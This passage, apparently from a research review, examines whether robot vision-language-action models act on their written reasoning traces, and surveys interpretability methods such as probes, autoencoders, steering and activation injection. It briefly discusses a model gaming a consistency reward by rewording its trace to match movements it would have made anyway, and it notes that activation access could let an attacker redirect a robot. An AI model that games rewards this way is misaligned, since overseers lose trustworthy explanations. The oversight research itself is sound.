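Rewarding consistency improved consistency by 18 percentage points over rewarding the path alone, and by 4 points over rewarding similarity to expert reasoning. The path error was about 4% larger than when only the path was rewarded. One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and judged the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to Gemini's judgements. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on the link.

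A larger concern is that a model can earn this reward by changing its text to fit the movement it would have made anyway. We would then learn nothing new from more consistent traces about why the car moved. Foutter and colleagues' last experiment is relevant to this concern because it changed the scene. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. They then checked whether both the text and the path responded properly, and whether the text gave the hazard as the reason for the new path.

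The model that had learned to be consistent did this in 7.6% of its responses, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is 1.6 times as often, but only about five successes against three in 66 scenes. Looking at the path alone, it also responded more often, in 31.8% of cases against 15.4%, so the training may have affected more than the wording. All the models did badly, and none had seen generated images in training. In one altered scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

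### Changing the text and watching the robot

Replacing the text tests more directly whether it matters. Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA in ten simulated tasks that share one scene, with the same stove, drawer, bowl and other objects. The robot can't work out which task to do from the image alone, so it has to get this from words.

The researchers first gave the robot instructions that named the wrong object, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box." The success rate fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. They then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the robot's reasoning trace with the one it would have written for the correct instruction. The success rate rose to 59.3%, with improvements of 10 to 87 percentage points across all ten tasks. The robot's movements must therefore have depended on the trace, because nothing else in the input named the right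 goal.

The recovery was only partial. Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the test that the corrected robot would end up 5 to 15 points below its normal success rate, but it was 38 points below. The wrong instruction was still in the input and may have competed with the trace. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from adding a correct trace and how much from removing a wrong one. The researchers suggest testing this by giving the robot a wrong instruction with no trace.

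Wrong text in a trace can also mislead the robot, so whoever is able to edit it can do harm as well as good.

Karnik and colleagues got a very different result with the same model, DeepThinkVLA. They trained a second model to read the trace as the robot writes it and estimate how likely it is to be correct. When the estimate is low, the system shifts the robot's choice of the next words towards better ones. This raised the share of correct statements from 69.3% to 90.2% for whether the gripper was holding something, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for what to do next. But the success rate over 1,509 attempts barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

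The gripper's movements help explain this. When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was going to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way during the next ten movements only 9% of the time. It moved the opposite way 15% of the time and hardly moved the rest of the time. These figures may understate how well the robot's actions match its writing, since a robot that writes "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still far away has good reason not to close its gripper yet. But that doesn't explain the opposite movements. With the corrected traces, the share of matching movements rose only to 14%.

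The researchers also replaced whole traces in 100 attempts. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text and 91% with no text. None of these differences was statistically significant, though an effect of up to about 10 points could have gone unnoticed.

### Why the same robot gave different results

The most likely explanation is that the trace matters when the robot can't get the same information elsewhere. In Trinh's experiment, the instruction was wrong and the image fitted all ten tasks, so only the trace could supply the goal. In Karnik's, the instruction was right and the cameras showed whether the gripper was holding anything, so a correct sentence about the gripper added little information.

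The two teams also corrected different things. Trinh's replacement traces named the right object. In Karnik's tests, DeepThinkVLA's statements identifying objects were already 94.4% correct, so there was little left to fix. The experiments also used different versions of the simulated tasks, and nobody has yet tried both kinds of correction under the same conditions. A good test would take a robot that is failing despite a correct instruction and compare the effect of correcting the object's name with that of correcting the gripper's state.

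If this explanation is right, a person can probably use the trace to redirect a robot that has misunderstood its task, as Zawalski's operators did when they told the robot which object was the screwdriver. Correcting the robot's description of a clumsy grasp probably won't fix the grasp. The explanation also implies that a successful correction doesn't show that the robot's usual traces are faithful, because the text may override the other inputs when they are wrong but have almost no influence when they are right, which is most of the time.

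Alpamayo 1.5's actions depended more on its written reasoning, or trace, than DeepThinkVLA's did. In one example, the car was turning left at a yellow arrow, but the trace referred to the green light for traffic going straight on. When Karnik and colleagues substituted a correct trace, the model planned to stop, and its path error fell from 8.8 to 2.0 metres. Their automatic correction raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. In simulated driving, the model wrote about 2.2 times as many statements about braking in the most difficult scenes, and the total slowing after those statements increased even more.

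In those 300 difficult scenes, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The researchers chose these scenes because the uncorrected car strayed far from the human driver's path, so some improvement was likely on a second attempt anyway. But a simpler method, which picked the best of four complete traces, left the collision rate there at 15.3%. Over all 888 scenes, the rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which wasn't statistically significant.

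This is compatible with Foutter's comparison of 200 Alpamayo samples. A car can follow its text when the text changes from "drive on" to "stop," and further training can still make its steering more accurate while the text stays the same.

### Checking the movement against the plan

A robot can also write a correct plan and then make movements that don't carry it out. In Wu, Li and colleagues' *Do What You Say* (2025), a robot wrote correct plans for all of its familiar tasks, and most of its failures came from its movements. For example, it might plan to pick up the soup but pick up the cream cheese.

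Their method, SEAL, leaves the robot's network as it is and adds a check before each part of the plan:

1. The robot writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates several possible sequences of movements, usually ten.
3. A simulator predicts how each one would end.
4. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

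On new combinations of familiar tasks, SEAL improved success by up to 15% over earlier methods. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, SEAL succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. More candidates helped, but with diminishing returns, because the check can't help if all ten sequences are bad.

Wu and colleagues describe this as making the robot's reasoning more faithful, meaning that its movements achieve what its text describes. This is closer to Foutter's consistency than to proof of what caused the movement. But in SEAL, the written step does help decide which movement the robot carries out. As with CW-Net, this accounts only for the choice among the candidate movements, not for how the network produced them. If the written step is wrong, the check will favour movements that carry out the wrong step.

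The decision took 347 milliseconds with ten candidates, mostly because of the vision-language model. Wu and colleagues tested SEAL only in simulation, where the predictions came from copies of the same simulator and were almost perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and its predictions would be worse.

### The time it takes to write

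Writing a trace slows the robot down because the model generates tokens one at a time. Zawalski's robot had to produce about 350 tokens for each movement instead of seven. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on speed. The last two rows of the table come from Karnik's experiments with Alpamayo 1.5.

| Model | Text before acting? | Computer | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's robot model | Yes | RTX 4090 | 0.3 to 0.5 movements a second |
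| Chen's robot model, with optimised software | Yes | H100, a faster data-centre processor | 1 to 1.2 movements a second |
| Chen's robot model | No | RTX 4090 | 3 to 4 movements a second |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | H100 | About 1.3 seconds per decision |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with corrected text | Yes | H100 | About 2.3 seconds per decision |

The robot was therefore roughly nine times slower with text on the same computer. The 1.3-second figure for Alpamayo follows from Karnik and colleagues' estimate that their corrections add 81% to computing time. At 45 mph, a car covers about 25 metres in 1.3 seconds. It can keep following its previous path in the meantime, but that path doesn't account for anything that has happened since.

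Most people would also need about a minute to read 350 tokens, but a new trace arrives about every second. A display for a safety driver could show only the current step, like the short phrases in the Minecraft experiment.

To save time, Zawalski and colleagues let the robot keep its plan for five steps and rewrite only the rest of its reasoning, which made it 24% faster. Its success rate was 72%, compared with 63% when it rewrote everything, but this comes from only 25 trials. Running two copies of the model, one to update the plan and one to act, increased speed by 40% but needed twice the computing power.

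Chen's robots save the most time when they learn from traces but don't write them while acting. In the 90 simulated tasks, they did almost as well this way as when they wrote traces. On a real arm with more varied tasks, they still did better than ordinary VLAs but worse than robots that wrote traces, more often picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. The version trained both with and without writing traces can also write one when someone wants an explanation. But that text would come from a different way of running the model, so if a robot made a mistake without writing anything, a trace it writes afterwards may have little to do with what went wrong.

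### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Other recent models keep an intermediate step before acting but don't put it into words. One aim is to save time. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is also too coarse for controlling movement. A sentence such as "put the bowl on the plate" stays the same through dozens of small movements and gives little information about the next one.

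The model produces at most two internal "thoughts" before each group of 16 movements. Each thought is a list of numbers, which the model compresses to 128 numbers. During training, a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, has to predict the correct movements from the compressed numbers. This encourages the first copy to produce numbers that another network can use, but nothing in the training encourages it to make them understandable to a person.

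The researchers compared the method with π0.5, a strong existing VLA, on a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, their positions, the wording and the task. Average success rose from 58% to 64%. The gains were largest when objects had moved (from 26.8% to 39.3%) or the goal had changed (from 24.8% to 37.1%). On two real robots, the model completed about 69% and 75% of the steps in its tasks, which the paper reports as improvements of 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5.

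The first robot, which has two arms, called the model ten times a second, and the second, which also drives around, called it twice a second. Both rates are higher than the 1 to 1.2 movements a second that Chen's robot made with text, but they don't show how much time the new model saves by leaving out the words, because the robots, computers and tasks were all different and each call to the new model produces several movements. The success rates aren't comparable with Chen's 90.8% either, because the benchmark was much harder.

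Engineers can still learn from the internal thoughts. Wu and colleagues reduced them to points on a graph and watched how the points moved while a robot sorted clothes. In one trial, the robot was reaching for a pair of green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. The points first followed the pattern for socks on the left, then moved towards the pattern for socks on the right. In another trial, people threw other objects into view, and the points stayed in one place until the green socks appeared.

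These graphs suggest that the numbers track the robot's target, but the researchers could interpret them only because they knew where the socks were. An operator who wanted to tell this robot that the screwdriver is in the back right corner would have no written reasoning to correct. To find out what the robot had mistaken for a screwdriver, an engineer would have to search its internal numbers for something a person could name.

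## Looking inside large robot models

Without changing a VLA's training, engineers can record the internal numbers, or activations, that the finished model produces as it works and look for patterns that a person can name. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. In principle it works on any robot, even one that writes no reasoning and has no list of concepts, as long as the engineer has a copy of the network.

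### Four ways to examine a VLA

Suppose a VLA controls the arm with the mug, and an engineer wants to know whether it takes the laptop into account.

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular fact. The engineer records the activations at thousands of moments, labels each moment "laptop close" or "laptop far," and fits a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + … + b

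A positive score means "close." If the probe is right on recordings the engineer held out, the activations contain the information in a simple form. But the arm may never use that information, as with the translation in Bobu and colleagues' alignment formula.

A sparse autoencoder looks for features that nobody has labelled in advance. Single activations are hard to name because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time:

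features = the 64 largest entries of W × (activations − b), with all others set to 0

reconstruction = Wᵀ × features + b

Training adjusts W and b until the reconstruction is close to the original activations. The engineer then checks when each feature is active. If a feature is active whenever the gripper nears the laptop, "laptop nearby" is a reasonable name for it, though it may respond to any flat grey object.

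Steering means raising or lowering a feature while the arm is working. If raising the "laptop nearby" feature makes the arm swing wide across an empty desk, the feature affects the movement. A large enough change could disrupt any network, so the engineer should also try a random change of the same size for comparison.

Activation injection replaces many of a model's activations at once. An engineer records the activations while the robot arm carries a mug to a coaster, then asks the arm to close a laptop and keeps overwriting the new activations with the recorded ones. If the arm heads for the coaster, the recorded activations were enough to redirect it.

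### Units for "slow" and "low"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found units with recognisable meanings without training a second network. Each layer of a VLA includes a step that adds up fixed lists of numbers:

output = a₁ × v₁ + a₂ × v₂ + a₃ × v₃ + …

Each a is the activation of one unit and depends on the images and the instruction. Each v is fixed after training. Every v has the same form as the network's final output, so researchers can work out which words it would favour. One unit in a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, favoured words such as "slow," "slowest" and "calm."

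Häon and colleagues found recognisable patterns among the top words for a vision-language model's units about as often after the model was trained to output movements as before, even though that training doesn't reward it for keeping its vocabulary. Their test was fairly loose, since a unit passed if four of its top 30 words had something in common.

The researchers steered a robot by fixing the activations of a chosen group of units at a set value. They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks. Activating "fast" units made the gripper move about 28% further on average than activating "slow" units, but the effect ranged from almost nothing to very large depending on the number of units and how strongly they were activated. In a separate test of "up" units, nearly all the effect came from the later half of the network.

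They then tested π0 on a real arm. In one task, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket. The researchers had trained the model on 75 recordings in which people carried the penguin at three heights, always with the same instruction. In the other task, the arm put a toy seal on a plate, after the researchers had trained the model on 120 recordings at three speeds. For each test, the researchers raised six units and compared ten runs.

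Steering the "low" units produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" units produced the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" units made little difference, perhaps because the arm's normal behaviour was already high and fast. Six random units also made little difference. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

However, in the speed test the arm carried out only its normal movements, while the computer calculated what each steered version would have done next. The results show that steering shortened the planned movements, but they don't show that a slowed arm would still get the seal onto the plate.

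The names are also approximate. Two of the six "low" units also favour "high," and the "slow" group includes units the researchers chose for the word "safe." Häon and colleagues warn that a group could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck," and that a unit's meaning can change between models and tasks.

### Replaying one task during another

A robot can succeed at a task over 90% of the time but still fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a VLA that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot dropped the soup on the floor. They wanted to know whether such a robot looks for the basket or repeats a movement towards where the basket used to be.

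Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs and ACT, a smaller model that takes no instructions, in over 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce the next 50 movements. They recorded the action expert's activations during one task and injected them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction.

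To decide which task the robot was following, they compared the direction of each movement with the same moment in normal runs of both tasks:

difference = similarity to the old task − similarity to the new task

Similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If a movement scores 0.9 for the old task and 0.2 for the new one, the difference is 0.7, so the movement counts as the old task. The main results leave out near-ties, where the difference is between −0.05 and 0.05.

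| Model | Followed the old task, without near-ties | With near-ties | Measure used with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | Direction of the action |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | Direction of the action |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | Velocity of the gripper |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | Velocity of the gripper |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | One verdict for each episode |

The result for π0.5 is well supported. Across 1,968 episodes, the robot completed the new task only 2.6% of the time. When the researchers injected random numbers of the same overall size, the robot's movements resembled the old task about half the time, as expected by chance. Injection at half strength redirected the robot in 34 of 35 episodes, compared with 4 of 35 at quarter strength.

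The comparison between models is much weaker because the measures differ. X-VLA's 99.8% covers only a minority of the robot's movements, because 60% were near-ties. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two experiments. Injection into its action expert redirected the robot 78.6% of the time, and injection into its vision-language model did so 25.6% of the time. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower figure to the way its two parts alternate. But they could overwrite only part of each layer's output, so some of the original signal remained, which may also explain the lower figure.

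ACT can't serve as a comparison, because the injection didn't reach its output. Its movements were identical with and without it.

### Fifty grasps at the old position

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm with π0.5, which they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. They asked the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl and injected activations from a block-stacking task. It stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they swapped the two tasks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs and failed in the others because the soft toy was hard to grip. Without injection, it never did the wrong task in 49 runs.

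The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm and ran 50 more trials. Every time, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, usually on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours the wrong way round.

The researchers conclude that the activations encode a movement to specific coordinates, such as "go to this point and close the gripper." Such activations would send the arm to the old position regardless of what was there. If they had instead meant "pick up the toy," the rest of the network could have found the toy in the current camera image and sent the arm to its new position.

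But a simpler explanation is that the arm was just replaying recorded commands. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 movement positions, every time the network ran, so the current image had almost no way to affect the movement. π0.5 starts from random noise when it generates movements, and Grant and colleagues found in simulation that reusing the old noise along with the old activations reproduced the old movement exactly. They also reused the noise on the real arm.

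Suppose you recorded the signals to someone's muscles as they reached for a mug, then moved the mug and played the signals back. Their hand would close where the mug used to be, even though they had originally found it by looking. Similarly, even a VLA that tracked objects perfectly would probably have failed all 50 trials of the moved-object test. The unmodified arm, given the same task, did reach for the object in its new position.

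The better evidence for memorised positions comes from runs without injection. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In one of their own simulated tasks, the robot failed in all 25 starting layouts of one set but succeeded in 23 and 20 of the 25 in the two neighbouring sets. On the real arm, after the injected recording ended, the robot repeated fragments of its trained tasks at their usual positions.

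Memorised positions are therefore a likely cause of some failures, though the positions might be relative to other objects rather than to the table. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the whole scene together to tell these two cases apart, but they haven't tried it. They also mention another team that saw the same kind of failure in π0.5 and attributed it to changes in the part of the model that processes images.

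A stronger test would inject the goal early in the network, before the robot has worked out where to move, and then move the object. Grant and colleagues have done the first step. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 attempts. Adding a single pattern for the missing instruction at about the second layer of the vision-language model raised this to 113. With a random pattern of the same size, it completed 6. If the robot still found the object after it was moved, the pattern would have to represent something closer to "the toy" than to a place on the table.

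### When the robot has the instruction but doesn't follow it

Grant and colleagues also changed or removed the instructions. In the object tasks, the scene usually makes clear what to do. In the goal tasks, the same scene allows several tasks, so the robot needs to be told which one to do.

| Model and tasks | Success with the correct instruction | Success with no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, object | 100% | 96% |
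| OpenVLA-OFT, goal | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5, object | 93% | 70% |
| GR00T N1.5, goal | 97% | 0% |
| π0.5, object | 91% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA, object | 89.2% | 0% |

Most of these models relied on the instruction much more when the scene alone didn't determine the task. Even then, a model could use the instruction without following its meaning. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Changing the name of the object in the instruction didn't significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up.

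However, linear probes on the activations identified which kind of instruction a model had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy in all five VLAs. So a probe could identify "don't carry the mug" as a negated instruction while the arm carried the mug anyway.

The 99% is weak evidence that the network represented the instructions' meaning, because a probe could tell many of them apart by their length or a single word. This strengthens the warning for certifiers. If a manufacturer shows that the word "stop" can be read from its robot's activations, the certifier still has no evidence about whether the robot stops.

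Grant and colleagues' movement probes recovered enough information to predict the robot's next movement very accurately. To test whether the robot used this information, they removed the directions that the probes relied on, and the robot failed its tasks. The added goal pattern is better evidence, because it made the robot do something specific rather than just fail.

### Changing a few words of the instruction

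In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi examined smaller changes in wording. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction ("right" for "left"), naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and removing the instruction entirely.

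They used activation patching, which resembles injection but changes one layer at a time:

1. Run the model with the correct instruction and save its activations.
2. Run it again with the altered instruction.
3. Repeat the second run, but restore the saved activations in one layer.
4. Measure how much this changes the error between the predicted movement and the one the human demonstrator made.

If restoring a layer changes the error a lot, that layer carries information about the wording that matters for the movement.

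π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T responded strongly to reversed directions and to missing instructions. They responded much less to synonyms, and little to the name of an object that wasn't there. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that the object's name hardly affected where π0.5 reached. A robot that barely reacts to a request for an absent object is unlikely to tell the user that it can't find the object.

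Wulff and Cangelosi say the earlier finding shows that fine-tuned VLAs are "effectively vision-only." That goes too far, because π0.5's success on the goal tasks fell to 5.8% without an instruction. But their broader point, that the two studies are compatible, seems right. A word can change the predicted movement slightly without changing whether the robot completes the task, and Grant and colleagues mostly counted completed tasks.

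But the study didn't run a robot, simulated or real. The researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they can tell that "right" changed the predicted movement, but not whether the arm would have moved to the right.

In GR00T, reversing a direction in the activations had some of the largest effects on the robot's movement but hardly changed the overall activation pattern. An engineer who looked only for large internal changes would have missed this direction. Together with the probe results, this means that the prominence of information in a network is not a reliable guide to how much it matters.

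The study also found that a popular shortcut can fail. Restoring layers one by one is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the error is to small changes in each activation. For GR00T, the estimates closely matched the direct tests, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, no better than chance, and for reversed directions the two methods disagreed about whether the error rose or fell. Engineers therefore can't assume that the shortcut will work on one robot model because it worked on another.

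### Choosing which parts to train

Knowing which parts of a network matter for a task can also make training more efficient. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this idea to teach a real robot arm new tasks from 20 demonstrations each.

They looked at attention heads, the small units that decide which parts of the input a network combines. The part of π0 and π0.5 that they examined has 144 of them. For each head, they took a moment from one demonstration and found the moments in other demonstrations where that head's activations were most similar. They averaged the movements people made at those moments and compared the result with the real movement:

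score of a head = average of (predicted movement − real movement)²

Suppose the arm moved 3 cm to the left, and the movements in the three most similar moments were 2, 3 and 4 cm in the same direction. The prediction is 3 cm and the error is 0, so this head groups situations that call for the same movement. Mitra and colleagues kept the 20 heads with the lowest scores and trained only those and the layers attached to them. They compared this with applying LoRA, a common method of adapting large models, to all the heads.

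| Task | π0, all heads | π0, 20 heads | π0.5, all heads | π0.5, 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a mug | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press a button hard | 45% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Pick up a cube | 75% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 60% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Push a cup to a bowl | 10% | 17.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

The selected heads did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Each percentage comes from 40 attempts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is encouraging. Training changed 96% fewer parameters and took 14% to 21% less time. Choosing the heads took about 12 seconds.

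With only 20 demonstrations, training fewer parameters might help regardless of which ones are trained, but the choice seems to matter too. When the researchers instead picked 20 heads by adding noise to each head and measuring how much performance dropped, the robot put the marker in the mug only 15% of the time, compared with 80% using their own method. The heads that matter most to the robot's performance may therefore not be good ones to retrain.

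This is one of the few cases where studying the internal parts of a robot's model directly improved learning efficiency, but nobody had to understand the parts. The 20 heads have no names, and although the researchers published pictures of where some of them attend, the method doesn't depend on those pictures.

### What a reconstruction leaves out

Reading the activations of a vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't affect how well it works, but changing them through a sparse autoencoder can. To test whether the autoencoder's features capture what the robot needs, Grant and colleagues replaced the VLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue running. They compared autoencoders that treated each planned movement separately with ones that averaged over all the movements in a plan.

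| Model | Normal success | Movements separate | Movements averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging could ruin a plan by erasing the differences between its movements. Suppose π0.5 plans 25 movements with the gripper open and 25 with it closed, and one activation is +1 for open and −1 for closed. The average is 0, so all 50 movements get the same value whether the gripper is open or closed. Reconstruction error, the usual measure, was still at most 5% for the averaging autoencoders, so an engineer who checked only that number would have trusted features that left out most of what the robot needed.

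For X-VLA, averaging worked better, so there is no safe default. There is a gentler way to make changes, which is to leave the original activations in place and add only the difference that the engineer wants:

new activations = original activations + Wᵀ × (changed features − original features)

In small tests on three of the models, this removed most or all of the damage from averaging. The researchers report no such result for π0.5. The method works because it keeps whatever the autoencoder missed, but that part then continues to influence the robot without appearing in any list of features, much like the extra information in CW-Net's concept ratings.

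Features also don't match concepts as neatly as their names suggest. Grant and colleagues found 79 named concepts, such as "open," "push" and "bowl." Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the cases they tried, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same concept. In π0.5's action expert, switching off one feature often made the robot fail completely. An engineer can't learn much about what a feature does from either result.

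### Who could use these methods

Each model needs its own set of features, and sometimes each setting needs its own too. An autoencoder trained on X-VLA's activations in one simulator reconstructed activations from that simulator almost perfectly, but did very poorly on those from another simulator with a different robot arm. An engineer who names a few hundred features may have to start again after the next round of training.

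The amount of computing needed depends on the method. Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on A100 data-centre processors for their six models and stored over seven terabytes of results. Häon and colleagues' method needs no extra training data, but someone must read through lists of words and choose the relevant units. None of these methods needs new robot demonstrations unless the engineer also retrains the robot.

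All of them need access to the network's internal numbers, which the manufacturer has but customers often don't. Grant and colleagues point out that the same access would let an attacker redirect a robot without retraining it.

This work is most useful to engineers. Grant and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for models with a separate action expert. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action expert. If it hesitates and never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the vision-language part. They derived the rule from faults they had caused themselves, so it still needs to be tested on faults that arise naturally.

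An accident investigator could use the same tools on a robot's recorded, unlabelled activations if the manufacturer had kept the matching version of the network. A probe might show that the activations encoded a person's presence, and rerunning the network without that information might show whether it affected the robot's actions.

A co-worker needs something much simpler, perhaps a warning light connected to a probe. Probes predicted with about 96% accuracy whether GR00T's attempts would succeed. But GR00T normally succeeds in about 84% of attempts, so a light that never came on would be right that often. The light's usefulness to the co-worker depends on how many failures it catches and how early.

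Grant and colleagues' study had no human participants, and Häon and colleagues measured only what the robot did. To find out whether these methods help a certifier, researchers could prepare several robots that all do well in a standard test, including some that have memorised where the objects are. They could give one group of certifiers the usual test results and a second group the feature browser that Grant and colleagues have put online, then ask both groups which robots will fail when the basket moves five centimetres. For comparison, they should let a third group move the basket and see which robots fail.
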